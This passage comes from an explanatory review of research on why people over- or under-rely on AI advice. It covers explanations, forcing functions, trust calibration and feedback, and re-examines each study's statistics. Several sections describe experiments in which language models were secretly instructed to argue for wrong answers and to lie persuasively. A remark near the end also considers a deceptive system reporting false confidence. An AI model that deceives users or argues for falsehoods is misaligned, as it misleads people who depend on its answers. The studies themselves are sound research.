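| Law questions | Short argument for the wrong option | Answer and confidence | Less accurate |
| Book reviews | Highlighted words | Answer and confidence | More accurate |
| Easy and medium mazes | Route through a wall | Answer only | No clear difference |
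| Hard mazes | Route through a wall | Answer only | Less overreliance |
| Hard mazes | Directions in words | Answer only | No clear difference |

### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these differences by arguing that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain by it, perhaps without being aware of doing so. On this account, people accept the AI's answer when thinking does not seem worthwhile, so their reliance on it is not simply a result of bias or carelessness.

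Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the account in words, but a simple inequality expresses the same idea. A user checks the advice if

*q* × *d* × *v* > effort of checking

where *q* is the chance, in the user's opinion, that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking will reveal the error and lead to the right answer, and *v* is the value of being right instead of wrong. The left side is the expected gain from checking, in the same units as the effort.

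Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the task, which takes effort *s*. An explanation offers another way, which takes effort *e*. If both ways are equally good at revealing errors, the user will choose the easier one. The explanation then changes what the user does only if

*e* < *q* × *d* × *v* < *s*

If *e* is no smaller than *s*, the explanation saves no effort. If both *e* and *s* are below the expected gain, the user would have checked even without the explanation. If both are above it, the user relies on the AI with or without an explanation.

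Suppose a user earns 50 cents for a right answer, thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, and always catches an error by checking. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 1 × 50, or 10 cents. The effort values below are invented, and each is the smallest payment that would persuade the user to do the work.

| Task | Solving it alone (*s*) | Checking the explanation (*e*) | Without explanation | With explanation |
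|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted route | 3 cents | 2 cents | Checks | Checks |
| Hard maze, highlighted route | 25 cents | 6 cents | Relies on the AI | Checks |
| Hard maze, directions in words | 25 cents | 20 cents | Relies on the AI | Relies on the AI |

Only the highlighted route on the hard maze changes the user's behaviour. The payment also affects whether the user checks. If a right answer paid 1 cent, the expected gain from checking would be 0.2 cents and the user would check nothing. At $1.50, the gain would be 30 cents and the user would solve even the hard maze unaided. Trust affects the decision through *q*. A user who thinks the AI is wrong only one time in 50 expects to gain 1 cent from checking, so they accept its answer even on the easy maze.

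The account also suggests how need for cognition might matter, since people who enjoy thinking presumably mind the effort less. If avoiding the effort of the hard maze were worth about 8 cents to such a person instead of 25, they would check even without an explanation, so an explanation would not affect whether they caught the error. Explanations that are easy to check should therefore help most among people who dislike effort.

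Vasconcelos and colleagues tested for this interaction on hard mazes and did not find it (0.35, with an interval of −0.76 to 1.49). In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, however, explanations made less difference for people with a higher need for cognition. The researchers suggest that the hard mazes were so demanding that even people who like thinking relied on the AI. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

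The effect of payment is the best evidence that people choose whether to check, because it changed behaviour on mazes of the same difficulty. The effect of difficulty is more ambiguous, because someone who tries to solve a large maze, gets lost and takes the AI's exit still counts as overrelying. In the last study, people gave up more pay to have an explanation when the maze was harder (about 17 more credits out of 100) and when the explanation was a highlighted route rather than written directions (about 19 more). They evidently valued the help, but may not have used it to look for errors.

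### Where the account falls short

Bansal and colleagues' explanations may have done little good because they saved people little effort. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, and checking an argument about a law question against the passage takes about as much thought as answering the question.

Effort alone cannot explain why explanations did harm. A user can always ignore an explanation, so having one more way to check should never make anyone check less. For overreliance to rise, the explanation must also change *q* or *d*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, which would lower *q*. In the example, a user who came to think the AI was wrong one time in ten would expect to gain only 5 cents from checking, less than the 6 cents of effort it takes to trace a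 route.

A coherent but false explanation lowers *d*. If checking reveals such an error only three times in ten, the expected gain falls to 3 cents, and people who do check will usually still accept the false explanation. This is probably the main reason the mazes gave a different result from arguments in words. Anyone who looks at a line through a wall can see that it is wrong, but an argument for a wrong answer can convince even a careful reader.

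Research on moral advice partly supports this. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined how people revised their judgements of everyday moral dilemmas after getting advice from a language model. In one study, the model gave good reasons, obviously absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

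Absurd reasons have a similar effect to the blue route in the maze, since people can see what is wrong without effort. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without any, which counts against the idea that an explanation always works as a sign of competence.

Landes and colleagues also found that when people talked to a real language model, neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how much it persuaded them. This fits the inequality badly, because a poor record should raise *q* and make people more careful. But moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so it is unclear what people would gain by catching an error, and the result may not carry over to questions of fact. The researchers conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough. People who do this would reject nonsense but still accept plausible falsehoods.

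Weak explanations also reduced reliance in an experiment with 80 people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked participants whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then showed them the answers of an AI that was right half the time. For one group, ChatGPT had written a justification of each answer based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, and the group was more critical of its performance but reported more trust in it. By chance, the group had been more accurate before seeing any advice (70 per cent against 63), which may have made its members more willing to keep their own answers. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

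Recent papers still summarise the evidence on explanations as mostly negative. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work shows that ordinary-language explanations supporting the AI's answer cause overreliance, because people believe plausible text without examining it. The paper proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't reject good advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) likewise write that explanations alone do not solve the problem and may make it worse. These summaries fit explanations that argue for an answer, as a chatbot's usually do, better than explanations that let people check the steps.

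### Cognitive forcing functions

Designers can try to make people think instead of making checking easier. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and requires or encourages thought first. Doctors already use them, for example a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a rule that they must exclude an alternative.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a similar-tasting one to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing another.

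Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The others were given one of three forcing functions. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. These designs gave people time or a reason to think, but none asked them to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues later described the experiment that way.

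| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions reduced acceptance of its suggestions by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers. People still did much worse than those who answered the same questions without AI. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, 9 per cent were right with a forcing function when the AI was wrong, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw the suggestion at once and 18 per cent of those without AI.

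The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations. It therefore shows that forcing functions help people who receive explanations, but it can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as a way of making it harder to rely on the AI. Their account could also explain the effect another way, since people who have already answered, or who must wait 30 seconds anyway, need less extra time or effort to work on the problem. On either reading, a button that takes only a moment to press should have a weaker effect than the other two designs, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three.

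Users rated the forcing functions as more complex than the simpler designs (an average of 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people like the most protective designs least. Their main evidence is that people who gave higher ratings for trust and liking did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation may arise partly because more trusting people follow more bad advice.

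### Whether people who enjoy thinking gain more

Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition and split them at the median score. Among participants who saw the AI's suggestion at once, those who scored high found the right ingredient on 66 per cent of all questions, compared with 45 per cent for those who scored low. When the AI was wrong, this advantage disappeared, and the two groups were right 8 and 9 per cent of the time.

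High scorers accepted more of the wrong suggestions, while people low in the trait more often chose an ingredient that was neither right nor suggested by the AI. So the trait was associated with better work but did not protect people against a wrong suggestion that came with an explanation.

| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, suggestion at once | High scorers, forcing function | Low scorers, suggestion at once | Low scorers, forcing function |
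|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient and replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it, and warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. However, they analysed the groups separately and based this conclusion largely on improvements that were significant in one group but not the other, which does not test whether need for cognition moderates the effect.

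In choosing the right ingredient, high scorers improved by 21 points and low scorers by 17, a gap of 4 points with a 95 per cent interval of about −11 to 19. On the full task, the gap in improvement was 6 points, with an interval of about −2 to 14. These are rough estimates calculated from the published test statistics, treating the groups as independent. High scorers may well gain more, but the data are also compatible with equal gains.

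The clearest result for people low in need for cognition is that forcing functions nearly tripled how often they found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. A prompt can therefore lead people who do not seek out mental effort to do some checking. However, their performance on the full task did not improve, perhaps because doubting the AI's suggestion does not help much if a person cannot then find the best replacement.

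Forcing functions lowered high scorers' trust in the AI from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking for the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people less inclined to think might accept stricter interventions.

### Prompts to reflect in newer tasks

People now often use AI for longer work than choosing an ingredient, and a pause may not be enough to find the errors in a draft of several hundred words. In an experiment published in January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews and restructuring meeting minutes. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing or inappropriate step, in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the matching draft.

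One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers counted them as overreliant if they didn't mention a planted error.

The only significant difference was between the group that looked for assumptions, which was the least overreliant, and the group that considered what might change, which was the most. Although the abstract presents the assumptions prompt as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, it did not do significantly better than no prompt. The control group may have thought carefully without a prompt, because everyone rated the draft twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

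People's opinions of the prompts did not match how well the prompts worked. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, most preferred the assumptions prompt, and one interviewee said the other prompt "interrupted my thought process".

Ghosh and colleagues measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking beforehand. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking were less likely to change their rating of the draft after the prompt (odds ratio 0.60), perhaps because they had judged the draft more carefully at the start.

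The results for accuracy are harder to interpret. In the regression, open-minded people had lower odds of an accurate answer (0.72), but so did the group that looked for assumptions, which had the highest accuracy in the raw data. Perhaps the regression predicted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, in which case open-minded people did better. Need for cognition had only a marginal association with accuracy. The regressions control for both traits but do not test whether people high in either one gained more from the prompts, so Buçinca and colleagues' question remains open.

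Other researchers build the prompt to reflect into the advice. Ghosh and colleagues cite trials from 2025 of partial explanations, which leave out some of the reasoning for the user to fill in, and of contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with a plausible alternative. They report that these approaches reduced overreliance and in some cases helped people learn.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of wording advice. Ninety-eight people judged 40 factual claims and could ask for advice on each. Some of the advice explained the evidence step by step, some consisted of questions about missing evidence, and some was deliberately absurd or misleading. Step-by-step explanations and direct statements of the evidence were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. Even the absurd and misleading advice was associated with modest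 gains, which the researchers attribute to people becoming suspicious and examining the claim more closely.

The experiment was exploratory, and each kind of advice always appeared with the same five claims, so the claims may account for some of the differences. Participants also received feedback after every answer and saw a picture identifying each kind of adviser. They could have learned to disbelieve a misleading adviser without thinking harder about the claims.

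### Whether forcing functions cost people good advice

Critics of forcing functions reply that people who hesitate over wrong advice will hesitate over right advice too. Vasconcelos and colleagues make this point about Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which forcing functions left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people followed right suggestions, but their other figures allow an estimate. One suggestion in four was wrong, so for those who saw suggestions at once,

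0.56 = 0.75 × *H* + 0.25 × 0.08, which gives *H* = 0.72

where *H* is the follow rate for right suggestions. The same calculation for forcing functions gives 0.67. People therefore seem to have followed about 5 percentage points less good advice, although chance could produce a difference of that size.

Forcing functions also reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed by 16 percentage points, so the effect was more than general distrust. Without forcing functions, people followed 72 per cent of right suggestions and 64 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 8 points. The gap grew to 19 points with them, and *d′*, a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.22 to 0.49. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found no sign that prompts made people reject sound drafts. The control group rejected them at the highest rate, though the differences between groups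 were not significant.

If people responded to AI advice as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a forcing function would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 21 per cent of suggestions were wrong. If 5 per cent were wrong, it would lower accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent. That loss could still be acceptable if accepting a wrong suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a good one, as it might in medicine.

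Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision. The AI's confidence could help to identify those cases. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 28 per cent of the less confident half of its verdicts on reviews, compared with 4 per cent of the more confident half. If the break-even point of 21 per cent applied there, using forcing functions only for the less confident verdicts would limit them to the group where they help. This would not work with a system set up to deceive, which could report high confidence in its false answers.

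## Trust in AI: general distrust and calibrated trust

People can also try to protect themselves from wrong advice by trusting AI less. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave and the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more were more easily misled. But about half the advice in those experiments was wrong, and participants reported their trust only at the end. A distrustful person can miss out on much more correct advice when the adviser is usually right.

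### Kinds of trust

*The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) draws on a review by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust in automation into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the system or context. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances, such as how busy the person is. *Learned trust* comes from experience, including how well a particular system has performed.

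Researchers can measure any of these kinds of trust. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured dispositional trust with statements such as "Technology is reliable", and trust in the system participants had just used with statements such as "I believe in the system". In the experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust*, people rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every question, so the researchers could track changes in learned trust. These measures can give different results for the same person, who may think technology is reliable in general but distrust a new diagnostic tool, then come to trust it after it has been right 20 times.

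In Lee and See's terms, a user's trust has low *resolution* if they trust a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. *Specificity* is how closely trust reflects differences between parts of a system or changes over time. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot's answers about the 1964 Olympics but doubt its answers about last month's news. If their trust also had high temporal specificity, it would fall soon after a faulty update made the chatbot worse.

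A general disposition to trust or distrust machines has no specificity, because it is the same for every answer. It can change how much advice a person follows, but it doesn't directly help them choose which advice to follow. It could still improve discrimination indirectly, because people who expect errors have more reason to check. Distrustful people might therefore catch more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones they have verified. Küper and colleagues summarise Lee and See as suggesting the opposite, that people inclined to trust may better understand when automation is trustworthy.

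### What distrust costs

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarises research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though its forecasts were better. Having even slight control over the algorithm reduced their aversion. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low resolution, since a few visible errors affected it more than the algorithm's better overall record.

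*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Sharan and Romano describe experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which laypeople relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect faded when experts had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement.

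The two findings are compatible, because people can start out favouring an algorithm and abandon it once they see it fail. People may also favour an algorithm regardless of how good its advice is. In Sharan and Romano's experiment, 171 adults played a card game in which they guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. They were assigned to receive no suggestions, suggestions supposedly from earlier players, or suggestions supposedly from an AI. People followed the AI's suggestions more than the other players', and those who reported more trust followed more suggestions, although the suggestions were right only by chance.

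Küper and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy people can lose by rejecting advice that is usually right. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 photographs were benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images. With its advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64 to 65 per cent. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 79 per cent of the time.

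In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 of them. Rejecting good advice therefore left 1,245 errors uncorrected, about 15 times the 82 errors that bad advice caused.

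In the same figures, when only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, it was the AI 71 per cent of the time. If the dermatologists had rejected 100 more pieces of advice at random in these cases, they would have avoided about 29 errors but left about 71 of their own uncorrected. General distrust improves accuracy only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of such disagreements.

Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers near the middle as wrong, so some of the "errors" were expressions of doubt. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. The volunteers may also have had good reason to doubt an unfamiliar tool, however accurate the researchers said it was.

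Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found a similar drawback among people who were confident in their own skill. They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest retirement savings. Each question had two good options, and the AI's advice always recommended one of them. The AI advised one group on every question. For the other group, it abstained on two of the middle questions, after telling participants that it would advise only when its input was valuable. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

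| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted advice | 38% | 53% |
| Self-rated experts: good option before and after advice | 65% → 78% | 71% → 87% |
| Others: accepted advice | 73% | 68% |
| Others: good option before and after advice | 61% → 90% | 60% → 85% |

With an AI that always advised, the self-rated experts started slightly ahead of the others and finished well behind. On average, they rated their confidence in the AI's recommendations at 78 out of 100, compared with 69 among the others, yet they followed those recommendations about half as often. A questionnaire that asked only about the AI would not have revealed their reluctance to give up their own answers.

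Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to accept advice relative to the others. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced effort, as these participants reported that repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement took less effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent. But the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether abstention would have made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The researchers measured need for cognition and attitudes to AI, but left both out of their main analyses.

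### Whether trust separates right advice from wrong

Dermatologists who trusted the system more tended to follow more of its advice, both right and wrong. Each additional point on the five-point trust scale was associated with switching to right advice about 5 percentage points more often and to wrong advice about 7 points more often. The gap between the two rates therefore shrank by about 2 points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from a fall of 7 to a rise of 3. These results don't show that either trusting or distrustful dermatologists judged the advice better. Because the AI was usually right, the more trusting ones would still have been slightly more accurate, by about half a percentage point.

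The paper overstates the strength of these relationships. It reports that trust explains 24 per cent of the variation in following right advice and 21 per cent of the variation in resisting wrong advice, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. The larger figures seem to be the correlations (.24 and −.21) misreported as shares of variance.

Dispositional trust mattered less. People who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the system. Through this higher trust, each additional point of dispositional trust was associated with following correct advice about 2.5 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 3 points more often. This goes against the suggestion that trusting people are better at judging when to trust. *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. Need for cognition predicted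 neither trust in the system nor the average weight the dermatologists gave its advice.

Küper and colleagues measured trust only after the task, whereas *Adjust for Trust* compares each trust rating with what the person did on the next question. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each participant did 30 problems and learned the right answer after each one. The simulated AI was right about 71 per cent of the time in the main versions of the experiment.

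When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The two comparisons divide the trust scale at different points, but a rough calculation gives a *d′* of about 0.9 at both ends, so the doctors could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. Their trust seems to have changed how much advice they accepted without changing that ability.

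Trust correlated between .80 and .95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. These correlations look stronger than the evidence for any one person because the researchers first averaged the answers at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals. This part of the work also included only 20 doctors. Because the analysis pools everyone's answers, it doesn't separate people who are always wary from people who have just seen the AI make a mistake.

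### Prior trust and misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured general trust in AI before the task and recorded responses to right and wrong answers separately. They recruited 205 people from an American university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written the explanations, which varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

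The table shows average ratings by prior trust. The numbers of people are estimates, based on 30 wrong answers per person.

| Prior trust in AI | People (approx.) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | 5 | 5.78 | 4.61 | 1.17 |
| Somewhat trust | 79 | 5.12 | 4.80 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 65 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 0.34 |
| Somewhat distrust | 35 | 4.40 | 3.86 | 0.54 |
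| Strongly distrust | 4 | 3.60 | 3.65 | −0.05 |

Fan and colleagues report that the most trusting users lost the most trust when explanations were misleading, yet still trusted the AI more than other groups did. The larger drop means that these users rated wrong answers much lower than right ones, which is a sign of good judgement, but this finding rests on about five people. The claim that they still trusted the AI more does not match the data, because people who only somewhat trusted AI rated wrong answers higher (4.80) than the most trusting users did (4.61).

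The three larger groups are more informative. People who somewhat distrusted AI rated wrong answers 0.94 points lower than people who somewhat trusted it, but they also rated right answers 0.72 points lower. Most of the difference was therefore general caution. The people who somewhat distrusted AI may also have been slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between their ratings of the two was 0.22 points larger. The 95 per cent interval for that figure is about −0.03 to 0.47, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person giving many ratings.

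Participants also gave a reason for each rating, and these reasons separate trust from knowledge more clearly:

- When people cited their own confidence about the answer, they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47.
- When they cited the explanation, the averages were 4.59 and 4.53.
- When they cited their trust or distrust of AI, the averages were 3.98 and 4.03.

People who judged an answer by their attitude to AI could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who judged by the explanation did no better, and they account for about 65 per cent of the ratings. The paper's main finding, that people trusted misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones, comes from this group. Across all ratings, right answers scored modestly higher than wrong ones, 4.81 against 4.43.

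Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted right and wrong answers almost equally (4.63 and 4.49), whereas the difference was about half a point in every group from 25 to 64 and 1.07 among the roughly five people aged 65 or over. Fan and colleagues describe older people as more sceptical, but those aged 55 to 64 trusted both wrong answers (4.75) and right answers (5.32) more than the youngest did. The gap between the two age groups was larger for right answers, which looks more like knowledge than distrust. Many of the youngest participants may also have been students recruited at the university, so age is hard to separate from how people joined the study.

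Familiarity with AI made little difference. The paper suggests that novices were especially vulnerable, but its "not familiar at all" group supplied only 38 ratings, almost certainly all from one person. The moderately and very familiar groups, which made up most of the sample, both rated wrong answers 0.35 points below right ones. The slightly familiar group distinguished between them better, with a difference of 0.66 points.

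Participants never gave answers of their own, so the experiment measured stated trust rather than reliance. The share of wrong answers was also far higher than most users would encounter.

### Believing predictions that nobody can check

Attitudes to AI can also matter when there is no right answer. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. Participants then read invented predictions about their own investing behaviour, which supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from their personality, and rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each one seemed. A random half received favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones.

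People with more positive attitudes to AI rated its predictions as more valid. Attitudes one standard deviation more positive were associated with validity ratings about 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale, and reliability ratings roughly 0.6 points higher. Belief in the paranormal had a similar effect on perceived validity (about 0.4 points), and people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's as well.

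Cognitive style, a combination of CRT and need for cognition scores, did not significantly predict belief. If anything, more analytic people rated the AI's predictions as slightly more valid, by 0.19 points per standard deviation (interval about −0.01 to 0.37), so any protective effect on perceived validity is probably very small. The estimates for reliability and usefulness were close to zero.

Because the study combined the CRT and need for cognition into one score, it is hard to tell which trait failed to protect people from believing the predictions. The spread of the total suggests that the researchers added two standardised scores. If so, the two measures were almost uncorrelated in this sample, and opposite effects could have cancelled out. Reflective people also had no way to check the predictions, which were about their own futures. Since every prediction was invented, the study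 shows who believes an AI more readily, but not whether those people would also believe a well-founded prediction more readily.

### General warnings and specific ones

If trust mainly determines how much advice people accept, lowering everyone's trust should do little to help them identify wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review evidence on this for advisers such as airline chatbots and medical assistants, which people use because an organisation backs them. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. A sceptical user may never check, or may check and miss the error. Of the 18 studies they tabulate, nearly all measured reliance but only two examined scepticism. They also found little work on stable differences between people.

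In one of these studies, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific AI-generated misinformation they read. In another, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, such descriptions give trust functional specificity. However, they can only help with errors that follow a pattern. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that no study has compared riskier and safer subjects within one experiment.

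Another approach is to adjust the AI's behaviour as a user's trust changes. In further experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, the AI gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance at moments of low trust by 13 to 31 per cent, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance at moments of high trust by 10 to 23 per cent. Giving supporting reasons every time was less useful and made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. These comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the reasons could have changed how often those moments occurred, so the groups may not be strictly comparable. The method also requires users to report their trust after every question, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

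## Persuasion in conversation and learning from an adviser's errors

People who use the same AI system every day could learn from its mistakes how far to trust it, if they notice them. Mistakes may be harder to notice in a conversation, where the system can defend a wrong answer against objections. Cameron Jones, Julia Wong and colleagues studied this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

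Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions were hard, and students got only about half of them right. One was about which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up (forwards). Another was the CRT's lily-pad puzzle, reworded to be about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day.

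Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window. The adviser was usually a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a set answer, and to lie if that strengthened its case. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, on half of them or on none. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

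The table shows how many people accepted the AI adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
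| 3 | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 online adults) | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

About half of the 420 students in Experiment 3 saw only a short hint from the AI and had no conversation with it. The percentages in the table are for the students who did have a conversation.

### What feedback taught people

With feedback, people learned to discount a bad adviser. In Experiment 3, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67 per cent of participants, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48 per cent and the always-right one 38 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .35).

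In Experiment 3, the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question in every group. The 67 per cent are therefore people who gave up a right answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of, after the adviser had earned their trust. Feedback cut the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 percentage points (rough 95 per cent interval 9 to 45) and raised the always-right adviser's by 29 points (10 to 48). Knowing an adviser's record protects people against a bad adviser but makes them more likely to accept a good adviser's occasional error. In everyday use the benefit probably outweighs the harm, because a reliable adviser makes fewer errors.

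Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, so their results suggest that feedback can work without a financial reward. But their participants had an easier lesson to learn, because their adviser was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, whereas Shaw and Nave's assistant was right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

People who received no feedback noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 81 per cent if it argued for the truth and 48 per cent if it argued for a falsehood. Yet they did not hold the falsehoods against the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

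The choice of questions may also have prevented learning. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two the participant had confidently answered incorrectly. The always-right adviser therefore agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice, and so did the always-wrong one. Someone who judged an adviser by how often it agreed with their confident answers would have seen no difference between the two. Outside the laboratory, firm beliefs about familiar subjects are probably right more than half the time, so people may learn more without feedback than these students did. This would not help them with subjects they know little about, which are often the ones they ask an AI about.

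Other features of the experiments could have made people easier or harder to persuade than in everyday life. The students came from one American university, took part for course credit and had nothing to gain by being right. Someone with money or health at stake might check the advice more. The conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average, and five of them cannot reproduce months of using the same chatbot. The models were also instructed to argue for false answers, and an AI that gives a wrong answer by mistake may defend it differently. In Experiment 4, adults recruited online also responded to an adviser's record when they got feedback, but the experiment had no group without feedback.

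### Whether people gain trust or only lose it

Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the AI adviser at first and defer to it once it had proved reliable. They concluded instead that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see errors. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any track record. After four right answers it persuaded 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. When it had been right only half the time, it persuaded 55 per cent.

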